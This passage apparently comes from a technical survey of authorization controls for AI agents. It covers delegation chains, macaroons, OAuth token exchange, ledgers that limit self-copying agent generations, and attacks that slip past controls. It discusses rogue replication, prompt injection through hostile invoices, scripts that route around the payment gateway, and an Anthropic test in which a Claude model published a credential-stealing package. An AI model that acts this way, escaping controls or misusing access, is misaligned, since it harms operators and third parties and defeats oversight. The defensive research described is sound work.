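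Limiting a helper to the permissions it shares with its caller can also be too strict. Users at Tymshare had no permission to write the statistics file, so a compiler limited to their permissions could not have written it either. A helper that needs its own permissions has to specify whose authority it is using for each request. The wholesaler would be safer removing salaries from the reporting agent's standing access and letting authorized callers supply that permission.

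#### Assumptions and tests

Tallam assumes that the component making the decision is trustworthy, that the delegators' signing keys are safe, and that the agent's runtime lets this component intervene. If someone stole the accounts-payable agent's key, they could create new workers but could not give them more authority than the agent has.

Each step in Tallam's chain records the permissions the delegator had at the time. If the finance manager removes Keller from the supplier list at 15:00, the recorded permissions still include Keller until 16:00, so the gateway must also check the current list. *AgentCap* compares grants with a similar snapshot but also checks for revocations at every step. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the maximum permissions a delegation allows from those the agent may currently use, so the wholesaler could suspend payments by a worker that behaves suspiciously without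 rewriting its grant.

Tallam tested a program containing the decision component on 5,000 random chains of up to six steps. The calculated authority always matched the formula, and the program rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator didn't have. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average with a policy of 32 rules. The results don't show how well the program would protect a real company, because the agents and enforcement points were simulated. Tallam considers a full test with live agents the most important work still to do.

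### Macaroons

The gateway has to check that nobody has loosened a grant as it passed between agents. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holders can add restrictions, called caveats, but can't remove them. The design uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message. Nobody can calculate the result without the key or work out the key from the result.

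Suppose the gateway has a secret root key k and issues the agent a macaroon for grant 81. The agent adds two caveats before giving it to the worker:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "grant 81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "supplier = Keller")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "total <= 200 euros")
```

Each result is the key for the next line. The worker receives the grant's identifier, the two caveats and s2, but not s0 or s1. It can add a caveat for its helper, such as an earlier expiry, without contacting the gateway, by using s2 as the key for another HMAC. The worker would need s1 to remove the 200-euro limit, and it cannot calculate s1 from s2.

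When the helper requests a payment, the gateway repeats the calculation from k, compares the final value with the one in the token and checks each caveat. Adding "total <= 300 euros" would not raise the worker's limit, because every caveat must hold and the lower limit still applies. The gateway still keeps the running total.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the agent could require a fraud-checking service to approve each payment. The service would return its own short-lived macaroon as proof. Before sending both macaroons to the gateway, the helper has to bind the proof to the original macaroon so that a dishonest recipient can't reuse the proof elsewhere.

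The main drawback is that only the gateway can verify its macaroons. Verifying one requires the root key, and anyone with that key could create a macaroon without any caveats, so an auditor or another company can't check it independently. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version with public keys that avoids this, but the ordinary version is faster.

### Signed delegation chains

In a signed chain, each delegator signs the next grant with a private key:

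```
grant 1 = manager signs (agent's key,  permissions, expiry)
grant 2 = agent signs   (worker's key, permissions, expiry, H(grant 1))
grant 3 = worker signs  (helper's key, permissions, expiry, H(grant 2))
```

Anyone who trusts the finance manager's public key can verify all three grants, because each one contains the public key needed to check the next signature. The digest of the previous grant prevents the worker from attaching its grant to a broader one. *SentinelAgent* (2026) links its delegation tokens with the same kind of digest and requires every chain to start with a person.

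*AgentCap* checks a chain from the last grant back to the first. At each step, it verifies the signature and the narrowing of permissions, and checks whether anyone has revoked the grant. It never relies on an earlier result. An operator can also specify which types of agents may delegate to which others and how long the chain may be. The wholesaler could let each worker start one helper but prevent those helpers from delegating further.

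*AIP* (2026) carries signed chains over MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Its chained tokens can express restrictions as small logic programs. These programs are flexible, but an attacker could write one that takes a very long time to evaluate. *AIP* therefore limits evaluation to 1,000 iterations and recommends four simpler, fixed templates by default. *InterSAGE* (2026) avoids logic programs and checks each narrowing of permissions by intersecting sets and verifying a signature. That would be enough for the wholesaler, whose grants consist of lists, amounts and expiry times.

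### OAuth token exchange

Many companies already use OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access to online accounts. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another. The program sends an authorization server a token for the person it represents and, optionally, a token for the program that will act. The exchange is called delegation if the new token names both the person and the acting program, and impersonation if it names only the person. With impersonation, the gateway can't distinguish the helper from the finance manager.

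The new token can also list earlier actors, each nested inside the next. After three exchanges, the helper's token might contain:

```
{ "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "helper",
    "act": { "sub": "worker",
      "act": { "sub": "accounts-payable-agent" } } } }
```

The standard does not let the gateway treat this as a delegation chain. For an access decision, the gateway must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, here the helper. Earlier actors are "informational only", according to Jones and colleagues. The gateway therefore cannot refuse a 300-euro payment because the worker, an earlier actor in the chain, had a limit of 200.

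The authorization server has to put the 200-euro limit into the helper's token. The standard allows the server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to, and Tallam points out that a program can request and receive more permissions than an intermediary had. The exchange also creates no firm link between the two tokens, so if the wholesaler revokes the worker's token, the helper's may keep working unless the server has been set up to revoke both.

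Several draft proposals would strengthen the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and validate it across exchanges. *OAuth Actor Receipts* proposes adding separately signed evidence of earlier steps, because without it a service has to trust the latest token's issuer to have copied the chain faithfully. The wholesaler's existing OAuth software may not support these proposals.

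| | Macaroons | Signed chains | OAuth token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow a grant | Any holder | Any holder with the right key | The authorization server |
| Who can verify it | The service that issued it | Anyone who trusts the first key | Services that trust the authorization server |
| Role of earlier steps in a decision | Every caveat applies | Every grant applies | For information only |

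For payments, macaroons would be enough, because one gateway both issues and checks them. Signed chains would be better if a supplier's system had to verify that the worker was acting for the wholesaler.

### Naming the recipient's files in a grant

A signed grant names the worker's key but not the software using it. If an attacker replaces the worker's program and the replacement obtains the key, it can use the grant. Artifact signing can close this gap if the grant also names the worker's release:

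```
recipient    this worker's public key
release      digest of release 1.4.1
permissions  read invoices; pay Keller up to 200 euros
expiry       16:00
```

A launcher outside the worker checks the worker's files and releases the private key only if their digest matches the one in the grant. A substituted worker would have a different digest, so it would not receive the key. If the wholesaler does not trust the machine, remote attestation could provide evidence of the digest instead.

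The grant still has to name the key, because every copy of release 1.4.1 has the same digest.

The grant could name the publisher instead of an exact digest, which would let the worker install updates without a new grant. But the grant would also accept an old release with a known flaw, or a different agent from the same publisher, unless it specified the product and a minimum version. An exact digest is better for a worker that runs for two hours, while naming the publisher is more practical for a long-term arrangement with another company's agent.

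Many outside helpers can't yet provide the necessary evidence. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, proposes an "agent passport", a signed credential that links a running agent to its public key and can be checked offline.

Naming the release doesn't prevent the salary leak in the earlier example. The reporting agent is the genuine release, so its digest matches even though it answers a request it should refuse.

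### Stolen tokens and offline checks

An ordinary macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it. If the helper writes its token to a log, a thief who reads the log can pay Keller up to the remaining limit. A caveat can restrict the token to one network address. Requiring the helper to sign each request with its private key is a stronger protection, because a copied token is then useless on its own. This fails if the thief controls the helper's machine and can use the key there.

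Jones and colleagues warn that a thief may also be able to exchange one stolen OAuth token for others if the authorization server does not authenticate the program requesting the exchange.

Signed chains let a service verify a grant without contacting anyone, but the service then can't detect revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible when verification is entirely offline. It considers several compromises. The service can check each token with a central server, which adds a delay. Agents can instead renew their tokens every five minutes or so, or the issuer can publish a compact cryptographic summary that services check tokens against.

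*AIP* has no revocation in its first version and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. That might be acceptable for reading invoices, but a thief could spend the whole 200 euros in that time. Payments already pass through an online gateway, so the gateway should check whether the token has been revoked before each payment.

### When the permission misses the user's intention

Suppose the finance manager wants the worker to pay Keller only for chairs that have arrived. Keller sends a 180-euro invoice for chairs that haven't arrived, and the worker asks to pay it. Every signature is valid and the amount is within every limit, so the gateway allows the payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the same mismatch in a manipulated agent, which has permission but uses it in a way nobody intended.

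A narrower grant would help, such as one that covers a single invoice for 180 euros and requires a delivery record in the order system. Writing 60 such grants by hand would take away much of the benefit of using an agent, but software could generate them from purchase orders and delivery records. It should not generate them from the invoices, because it would then generate grants for false invoices too.

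A grant can also fail to capture what the grantor intended if it names tools instead of effects. In Tallam's example, a customer-service agent needs approval for large refunds but could issue several small credits instead, at the same cost to the company. Tallam therefore requires approval for any action that gives a customer something of value, whichever tool performs it. This works only if someone has correctly classified every tool that can perform such an action.

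*SentinelAgent* includes the user's intention in each delegation token, both as text and as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A system could compare this intention with a requested action, but the comparison would be much less exact than a spending limit. "Pay Keller for the chairs that arrived" and "pay Keller for the chairs that did not arrive" would probably have similar vectors. The wholesaler could send a payment to a person for review if the match is poor, but a good match should never override a limit in the grant.

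## Controlling copies, successors and their combined authority

When the accounts-payable agent starts a worker, it passes part of its own permissions to the worker and keeps running. An agent may instead replace itself with two modified versions. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend 100 units and run as a single process, and that produces two successors with harmless code changes. A reviewer checks each change separately, correctly finds that each successor stays within the original limits, and lets each one inherit the grant. Together, the two successors can now spend 200 units and run as two processes.

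Two successors can also hold permissions that are dangerous in combination, for example if one keeps the right to read confidential data and the other keeps the right to contact outside addresses.

Signature checks can't detect that an agent has been copied, because identical copies have the same digest. A system outside the agents has to record which copies are active and what each is still authorized to do.

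### A separate number for each copy

Zhu and Wang keep this record in a ledger, a database that the agents cannot change. Its entries are generations. A generation is one authorized lifetime of an agent, which begins when the ledger activates it and ends when the ledger withdraws its authority. The ledger gives each generation a number that it never uses again, then calculates an identifier. In simplified form:

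```
generation ID = H(root grant, number, parent, ancestors, manifest digest)
```

The root grant is the original permission that all the others derive from, such as the finance manager's grant of 1,000 euros. The first generation under a root grant has no parent, and every later generation has exactly one.

If the wholesaler runs two copies of release 1.4.1, they share a manifest digest but have different numbers, so the gateway can give them different limits and stop one without the other. An unregistered copy has no number, so the gateway refuses its payments. A clone using a registered copy's stolen credential is harder to detect because it presents that copy's number. The gateway would treat both processes as one copy, so they would draw on the same allowance and the total limit would still hold.

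The manifest in Zhu and Wang's prototype has eight fields, including digests of the code, the skills, the memory policy and the enforcement settings. The system prompt and the tool definitions have no fields of their own, and Zhu and Wang leave it to each operator to add anything else that affects security. The wholesaler should add both, because otherwise someone might rewrite the prompt without the agent needing a new number.

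### Dividing what is left

The protocol conserves authority, which means that a split divides the existing budget instead of copying it. For money, the rule is:

```
spent + left[1] + left[2] + ... + left[n] ≤ root grant
```

Here `spent` includes every payment made under the root grant, even by generations that have since stopped, and `left[i]` is the amount active generation i may still spend.

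Suppose generation 1 has spent 300 of its 1,000 euros when it asks to split in two. Its successors may share at most 700 euros, for instance 400 and 300. Later, generation 4 replaces generation 2:

| Event | Spent | Left to each active generation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 asks to split | 300 | No. 1: 700 | 1,000 |
| Generations 2 and 3 replace it | 300 | No. 2: 400; No. 3: 300 | 1,000 |
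| Generation 2 pays a supplier 150 | 450 | No. 2: 250; No. 3: 300 | 1,000 |
| Generation 4 replaces generation 2 | 450 | No. 4: 250; No. 3: 300 | 1,000 |

A payment moves money from `left` to `spent`, so their sum stays the same. Each split divides only what the parent has left, so an agent gains nothing by creating successors of successors.

Generation 1 loses its authority at the split. To keep working alongside a helper, the agent has to delegate part of its grant, subject to attenuation, instead of splitting.

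The permission to pay suppliers also needs a limit on how many agents hold it. In Zhu and Wang's mathematical model, a grant specifies how many generations may hold each permission at once. Their prototype is stricter and never lets two active generations hold the same permission. To use the prototype, the wholesaler would have to split the permission, for example by letting generation 2 pay domestic suppliers and generation 3 pay foreign ones.

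A separate ceiling limits the combined authority of all active generations at any moment. In the model, this ceiling can also forbid combinations, such as one generation reading salaries while another emails outsiders. The prototype enforces the limits on sums and the one-holder rule, but it does not enforce bans on such combinations in general.

Fixed shares can leave money unused. Suppose generation 2 had stayed active and spent its full 400 euros, while generation 3 had spent only 100 of its 300. Generation 3 could not pass on the remaining 200, because the protocol cannot merge two branches. The gateway would refuse generation 2's next payment even though the day's total was only 800 euros.

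If the wholesaler cares only about the total, a single shared balance in the gateway's database is simpler and avoids this problem. The gateway must then charge every copy, including new ones, to that balance. Separate shares are worth the added complexity when one copy might go wrong, because they limit how much of the budget it can spend.

### Replacing an agent without an overlap

An ordinary update starts the new version and then stops the old one. For a moment both can pay, and if the update program crashes at that point, both may continue. Stopping the old version first avoids the overlap, but a crash could then leave no agent running. Zhu and Wang replace one generation with another as follows:

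1. The candidate runs in quarantine without any authority.
2. Someone outside the proposer's control approves the candidate's exact manifest.
3. The ledger reserves the old generation's remaining budget for the candidate. The old generation can make no new payments while the reservation lasts.
4. In one transaction, the ledger fences the old generation, which permanently ends its authority, and activates the new one.

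When an agent splits, the ledger skips the reservation. It checks all the successors and makes the whole change in one transaction.

The same ledger puts payments and replacements in a single order, so every payment request comes either before or after any given replacement. Once fenced, the old program may keep running and sending requests, but the gateway refuses every new one.

The prototype has no timer for releasing an abandoned reservation. If the wholesaler stopped an update between steps 3 and 4, the agent could remain unable to pay until someone intervened.

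### Restoring old code without restoring the budget

Suppose generation 4 differs from generation 2 only in having the currency skill. Generation 4 pays a supplier 100 euros and has 150 left. The finance manager then discovers that the skill miscalculates, and the wholesaler restores generation 2's files.

Under the protocol, this rollback creates generation 5, which has the same manifest digest as generation 2 but needs a new approval and has generation 4 as its parent. It can therefore receive at most the 150 euros that generation 4 had left. The rollback does not restore the 250 euros that the agent has spent since generation 2 started with 400 euros.

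If restoring an agent's files also restored its old grant, the agent could spend its budget, roll back and spend it again. Zhu and Wang credit an earlier design, *ACRFence*, with studying this danger in agents that an operator restores from a saved state. If the wholesaler restored the ledger from last night's backup, the agent could also overspend, because today's payments would be missing from the total. The ledger therefore needs a way to recover that never discards an accepted entry.

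### Cutting off a line of descent

The wholesaler may discover a problem only after replacing the agent several times. Suppose generation 2 saved to its memory an instruction from a hostile invoice, and generations 4 and 5 inherited it. Generation 2's authority has already ended, but generation 5 is still paying suppliers.

Every generation's record contains a marker for itself and one for each of its ancestors. To revoke a whole line, the wholesaler adds a marker to a permanent list of cuts. The gateway allows a new action only if the two lists have nothing in common:

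```
markers(generation) ∩ cuts = ∅
```

If the wholesaler cuts generation 2, generation 5 can no longer pay, but generation 3 still can. Cutting generation 1 would stop generations 3 and 5. Fencing generation 1 at the split stopped neither, because fencing ends the authority of one generation without affecting its descendants.

The wholesaler doesn't have to find the descendants or message them. Even if a copy has been offline for a week, the cut applies to its next request, but only if that request goes to a service that checks the list.

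A cut also blocks an ordinary rollback. If the wholesaler cut generation 5 and then tried to restore older files, the new generation would descend from generation 5 and inherit the cut. When the active generation is the problem, the wholesaler should usually roll back without a cut, since the replacement already fences that generation.

To continue with a clean agent after a cut, the wholesaler has to issue a new root grant from outside the old line, with fresh independent approval. The ledger accepts the new grant only when no generation in the population is active, so generation 3 would also have to stop. This rule prevents an agent from escaping a cut by deleting an ancestor from its record, but it interrupts branches whose agents have done nothing wrong.

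The new root grant also starts with nothing spent. If the first root's agents have spent 550 euros and the finance manager issues another 1,000 on the same day, the total could reach 1,550. The ceiling would not prevent this because it limits what agents currently hold and does not count what agents under earlier roots have spent. The second grant should therefore be for no more than 450 euros.

The budgets last for the lifetime of a root grant and do not renew each day. To keep a daily limit, the wholesaler could stop all its agents overnight and issue a new root grant in the morning.

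### The ten assumptions

Zhu and Wang prove that authorized successors cannot exceed the limits, provided that ten assumptions hold:

| Assumption | What it requires at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Complete mediation | Every payment passes through the gateway |
| Authentic identity | Nobody can forge a generation's identity, a grant or an approval |
| Durable records | The ledger never loses a payment, a fence or a cut |
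| Complete lineage | The ledger records each generation's parent before activating it |
| Sound rules | The gateway keeps every detail that matters to a rule and adds up limits correctly |
| Atomic transactions | The ledger makes each change completely or not at all |
| Independent approval | The proposing agent does not control the approver, even under another name |
| No gain in a transfer | Successors receive no more than their predecessor has left |
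| Complete checks for cuts | Every activation and every new payment checks the list |
| Safe retries | Repeating a payment request returns the earlier answer and does not pay again |

Careful programming of the gateway and ledger can satisfy several of these, such as atomic transactions and safe retries. Complete mediation is much harder to guarantee because it depends on every other system the agent can reach.

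### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang set 32 test cases and their expected answers in advance. Twenty-four cases applied each of four kinds of change to each of six parts of an agent, such as its code or memory policy. The changes were a harmless rewrite, a reduction in authority, an increase in authority and an attempt to weaken the controls. The other eight cases covered legitimate replacements and attacks such as copying a budget, self-approval and reusing an old grant after a rollback.

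The ledger gave the expected answer in all 32 cases, allowing 14 and refusing 18. Zhu and Wang ran each case through two interfaces, one using direct calls and one using messages, and all 64 replays matched. The second interface tests how the system passes on requests, but it adds little evidence about the rules, because the same ledger decided every case. A separately written checker accepted all 64 records and rejected 28 falsified ones, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the surrounding digests to hide the changes.

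They also compared the protocol with four simpler methods:

| Method | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Keep the grant while the session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse every changed agent | 18 |
| Revoke along delegation links | 23 |
| Check each successor separately | 29 |
| The full protocol | 32 |

Checking successors separately looks nearly as good as the full protocol, but 24 of the cases involve a single change, for which a separate check is enough. Separate checks failed on copied budgets and on two cases involving inherited authority, the kinds of problem Zhu and Wang designed the protocol to handle. Zhu and Wang wrote minimal versions of the simpler methods themselves, so the figures do not measure how well any real product performs.

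To test recovery from crashes, Zhu and Wang stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving a replacement generation. After 12 of the crashes the old generation was still active, and after the other four the new one was. The two were never active at the same time, and the ledger never lost both.

In another test, two successors competed to replace the same agent, with the commands run in 32 different orders. One successor won each time, and the ledger rejected further actions by the old agent. The commands ran one after another, so the test doesn't show how the system behaves when requests arrive at the same time. The crash tests also don't cover a ledger spread over several machines.

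Zhu and Wang then connected the ledger to two public systems that change or reproduce themselves. OurArk can create descendants with modified files. One descendant started in a new process, and none of its 753 inherited tests failed, though five did not run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code. Zhu and Wang used its editing tool to make one change they had written themselves, then started the changed copy. In both systems, the ledger activated the successor and refused the predecessor's next action. Zhu and Wang did not run the Darwin Gödel Machine's full evolution process, so the protocol has not yet been tested on a model that repeatedly rewrites itself.

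The prototype checks digests and looks up each stated identity in a fixed table of who controls whom, but it does not verify public-key signatures or authenticate its callers. A program that could reach the ledger might therefore present itself as the finance manager and approve a successor. A real system would need signed grants and approvals, with the approvers' keys in its trust root. It could also require the publisher's valid signature on a release before accepting that release's digest into a generation's manifest.

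### Copies that never ask for authority

The ledger can refuse authority to a copy, but it cannot stop anyone from copying the agent's files and running them. A copy on the wholesaler's network could not pay through the gateway, though it could still use computing time and read whatever its machine allowed. A copy on someone else's hardware might not need the ledger at all. If it took a mailbox token, it could read invoices until the token stopped working. If it ran on a hosted model, the provider could still block its access, but no provider could do this to a copy that brought its own model.

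In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) discuss the extreme case, rogue replication, in which an agent gains the ability to copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid being shut down, and its copies continue after the original task has ended. Their framework, commissioned by Australia's industry department, distinguishes systems under one organization from those on the open internet. One organization can in principle reach all of its own agents, but no party can shut down every copy on the open internet. Outsiders may still trace those copies' actions to the company that deployed the first one.

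Reid and colleagues suggest limiting computing resources, the number of agents and total spending, and requiring human approval for some requests. The wholesaler could, for example, allow three running agents and one rented machine. These limits apply only to resources the wholesaler controls. Reid and colleagues also suggest using a model not capable enough to replicate in this way. They acknowledge that determining this capability threshold is more a task for AI laboratories and safety researchers than for the companies that deploy agents.

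### A package that ran on 15 systems

Harmful code can spread even when an agent doesn't copy itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model had to break into simulated computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

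The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a location the model had set up, and the model used them to reach more of the company's systems.

Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment. The 15 systems ran a package that the model had written, not copies of the agent. A ledger of agent generations would not have recorded any of them, because the package used credentials it found instead of requesting authorization.

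In July, Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) revised that view in September, concluding that the model reasoned in a biased way and disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a model to recognize that its code is about to reach real systems.

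### Keeping keys, machines and code out of reach

Key custody means storing a secret where the agent can use it but cannot read it. The payment gateway already does this with the bank token. The wholesaler could put the mailbox and order-system tokens behind a similar program and lock the agent's private key in a hardware chip. A copy of the agent on another machine would then have none of these credentials. It could still send requests through the original agent if an attacker controlled that agent while it was running, but the gateway's limits would apply to those requests. Custody also protects against packages like the one on PyPI, because code running on the machine would find fewer credentials to steal.

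Short-lived credentials limit how long a copy can use any it steals, provided that it cannot renew them. To prevent renewal, the issuer should require proof that the requester holds a key that cannot leave the original machine. Zhu and Wang mention *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, a design in which a child's credential remains valid only while its parent regularly proves that it is still running. This would suit workers, which should stop when the agent that started them stops.

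Host admission rules determine which machines may run the agent and receive its credentials. The wholesaler could name two servers, require remote attestation from each and allow no more than three agents across both. An outside machine would fail attestation and receive no credentials. A related rule could prevent the agent's cloud account from renting another machine without approval, so a copy could not run at the wholesaler's expense. Neither rule stops a copy from running on someone else's machine if it needs no credentials from the wholesaler.

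With signed-only execution, a machine runs only code signed by someone on an approved list. This would stop a modified successor that nobody had approved. It would also have stopped the PyPI package on any system whose list did not include the publisher.

The security company could not have used such a list on its scanner, which has to run unknown packages to test them. The company could have run them in a sandbox without real credentials or unrestricted internet access.

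Signed-only execution has to cover scripts, prompts and skills as well as ordinary programs, because otherwise a signed Python interpreter could run an unsigned script. Signed-only execution also cannot limit the number of copies, so the wholesaler still needs the limit of three running agents and the ledger to divide the budget among them.

### Copies under different names

A copy outside the wholesaler's control may register with other services as a new customer. If an exchange-rate service offers each agent 100 free requests, one operator with 50 registered agents can make 5,000. Each account stays within its limit, just as each of Zhu and Wang's two successors did.

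A Sybil attack, as Reid and colleagues describe it, uses many identities to gain influence or advantage. They report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent parties, though the other accounts were not necessarily all copies or hostile, since one person may legitimately run many agents.

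One proposal is to link every agent identity to a verified person or organization, so that a service can apply one limit to all of an owner's agents. But participation is voluntary on the open internet, and many agents that people run on their own machines have no organization to issue them an identity. A service that refuses agents without a verified owner will also turn away many legitimate ones.

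## Attacks that one control, both or neither can stop

The ledger limits what the agent's copies can spend, but it cannot detect a false invoice or an increase in the daily limit. Other controls cover some of these gaps, but a few attacks get past every control.

The table compares signing and runtime authorization for the payment agent. With signing alone, the installer verifies the release and the rules, but the agent holds the bank token and pays suppliers directly. With runtime authorization alone, the gateway checks every payment, but nobody verifies any files. The bracketed word in each row indicates the strongest support for that row.

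| Attack | Signing alone | Runtime authorization alone | Both | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted package (experiment) | Stops it | Limits payments | Stop it | An edited trust root |
| Malicious signed release (incident) | Accepts it | Limits payments | Limit payments and help find affected machines | Theft of data the agent may read |
| Edited policy (argument) | Detects the edit but enforces no limit | Enforces the false limit | Stop it | A bad rule with a valid signature |
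| Hostile invoice (experiment) | No effect | Refuses unlisted accounts and excessive amounts | Same as runtime authorization | A false invoice from a listed supplier |
| Over-wide delegation (experiment) | No effect | Refuses anything the delegator could not do | Also check which release receives the grant | A grant wider than the task needs |
| Duplicated agent (experiment) | Accepts every copy | Limits total spending if all copies share one budget | Also refuse altered copies | Copies that use credentials outside the gateway |
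| Stolen signing key (argument) | Accepts false releases until someone revokes the key | Limits payments | Also require approval of each new release | An approver who trusts the signature |
| Compromised host (argument) | Fails if the attacker swaps files after the check | Limits payments if the gateway runs elsewhere | Same, with hardware evidence of some changes | An attacker who controls the gateway |

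### Reasons for the less obvious verdicts

The gateway does little to detect a substituted package, because a request to pay looks the same whichever program sends it. In the tests by Fenoglio and colleagues, runtime checks did not fully make up for missing package verification. Mario Vuksan, of the security company ReversingLabs, similarly argues in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that a policy engine can determine whether an agent may install a package, but not whether the package is genuine. ReversingLabs sells file inspection, so Vuksan has an interest in this conclusion, but the tests support it.

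For the malicious signed release, the TanStack attack is evidence that harmful files can have valid provenance, but not that a gateway would then limit the loss. That second claim is based on reasoning rather than a test, and it applies only to payments, because a harmful release could still copy the supplier list from the machine.

Signing alone would detect an edited policy, but the agent could ignore even a signed limit if no gateway enforced it. A gateway alone would enforce whatever limit was in the file, even if an attacker had changed it. The wholesaler therefore needs both controls to stop this attack. The flaws in Copilot and Cursor show that attackers can alter settings, but they don't show how well a signed policy bundle would perform under attack.

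Payment rules in the system prompt would be a poor substitute for the gateway. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents that relied only on prompt instructions leaked data in all five attack trials.

Runtime authorization can stop an agent from giving a worker more authority than the agent itself has. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, rejects such a request instead of narrowing it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also passes the amount already spent down the chain, so a new worker doesn't start with a fresh budget. Neither design can detect that a worker allowed to pay any supplier needed to pay only Keller. The proof in *L3M* also no longer applies once a person issues a new grant, because people can give an agent more authority than its parent had.

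Someone who stole the vendor's signing key could publish a fake release 1.4.2. The combined design would not run it automatically, because its digest would differ from the one the wholesaler approved. But an employee who approves every update with a valid signature would approve this one too.

### Payments that break no rule

Suppose Keller sends an invoice for 640 euros, but the agent confuses Keller with Kessler, another listed supplier, and pays Kessler instead. The release is genuine, Kessler's account is on the list and the amount is below the limit, so every check passes.

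*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies actions that break a rule because of facts missing from the agent's context. A model cannot reliably recognize such a violation from the conversation alone. The paper's system, Sentinel, simulates each action's effect on a model of the organization's data, then checks the result against seven general rules. More simply, the wholesaler's gateway could look up the order number and refuse the payment if the order names a different supplier.

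This check depends on the order being correct. An employee who can create orders could still invent one for a friend's company that is on the supplier list. The daily limit of 1,000 euros would reduce the loss, but it could still reach 20,000 euros over 20 working days.

A policy with a genuine signature can also authorize the wrong payments. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, requires a person to authorize any policy change that gives an agent more permission, in some cases with biometric confirmation. That person might notice the extra zero in a limit of 10,000 euros if they check the amount. *AESP* also allows a payment when any of the agent's policies permits it, so a new policy with a 10,000-euro limit would override an existing limit of 1,000. The wholesaler would be safer with Microsoft's approach, in which a denial in any bundle takes precedence.

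### Allowed actions that add up to harm

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The wholesaler's gateway keeps a running total, so it would stop the third purchase.

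A running total is not enough if the check happens too early. In another of their examples, an insurer must refer a customer to a manager if the customer's past losses exceed $250,000. The agent finds losses of $210,000, and the check passes. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing repeats the check, so the customer receives an automatic quote despite losses of $285,000. Each step follows its own rule, so the insurer has to check the final figure just before it issues the quote.

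Kurady and colleagues argue that more accurate checks on single steps could never detect these violations, because no single step contains the necessary evidence. The argument is sound for such examples, but it does not show how often the problem occurs in real companies.

#### An experiment with invoices

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a check that follows data from one step to the next. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and try to send it to the auditor. An ordinary check would accept the request because the agent is allowed to send files to this auditor.

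The monitor records which files the agent used to make each new file, so it can detect that the attachment contains data from the full invoices and check this against the user's restriction. If the monitor finds a violation or lacks the information to decide, a gate blocks the action.

Hossain and colleagues tested the gate with two small language models on email, document and purchasing tasks. Each cell in the table is out of 120 runs.

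| | Llama, gate off | Llama, gate on | Qwen, gate off | Qwen, gate on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that caused a forbidden effect | 52 | 6 | 58 | 7 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 104 | 100 | 110 | 106 |

In a separate test, the monitor detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, and 60% without its record of how files were related. Detection fell to 75% against attacks designed to evade the monitor. The runs repeated 24 attack templates, and both models had about eight billion parameters, so the results don't show how the gate would perform against a much more capable agent.

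#### The gap in existing mechanisms

Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms on seven requirements. Limiting the combined effect of actions was the only requirement on which no family scored above "partial". Information-flow controls, which restrict where data can go, and provenance tokens, which record how an action came about, scored "partial". The other eight families scored "none".

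They also rated three example configurations: MCP with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, and a workflow between two companies. All three scored "none" on this requirement. Two of the reviewers rated each mechanism independently and initially disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings. The ratings cover only the literature reviewed, up to mid-2026, so a solution may have been published elsewhere.

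The requirement concerns combined information, not total spending. For example, an agent that may read every supplier's invoices and email any supplier could tell Keller what its competitors charge. The gateway can add up euros, but it can't measure how much an email reveals. The monitor by Hossain and colleagues helps when there is a stated restriction such as "totals only", but it can't determine what a competitor could work out from those totals.

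Some harm is also spread across companies, so no single company can see the total. A fraudster might send false invoices for 200 euros to 50 companies and collect 10,000 euros, while each company's gateway records one small payment. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organization's controls can reach. Banks or industry groups would be better placed to notice the pattern.

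### Paths around the gateway

The gateway can refuse only requests that reach it. If the agent writes a script that contacts the bank through a connection outside the gateway, a check on the agent's tools may record only that the agent ran a script. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that such a check cannot detect violations inside a generated script unless the environment splits the script into smaller steps.

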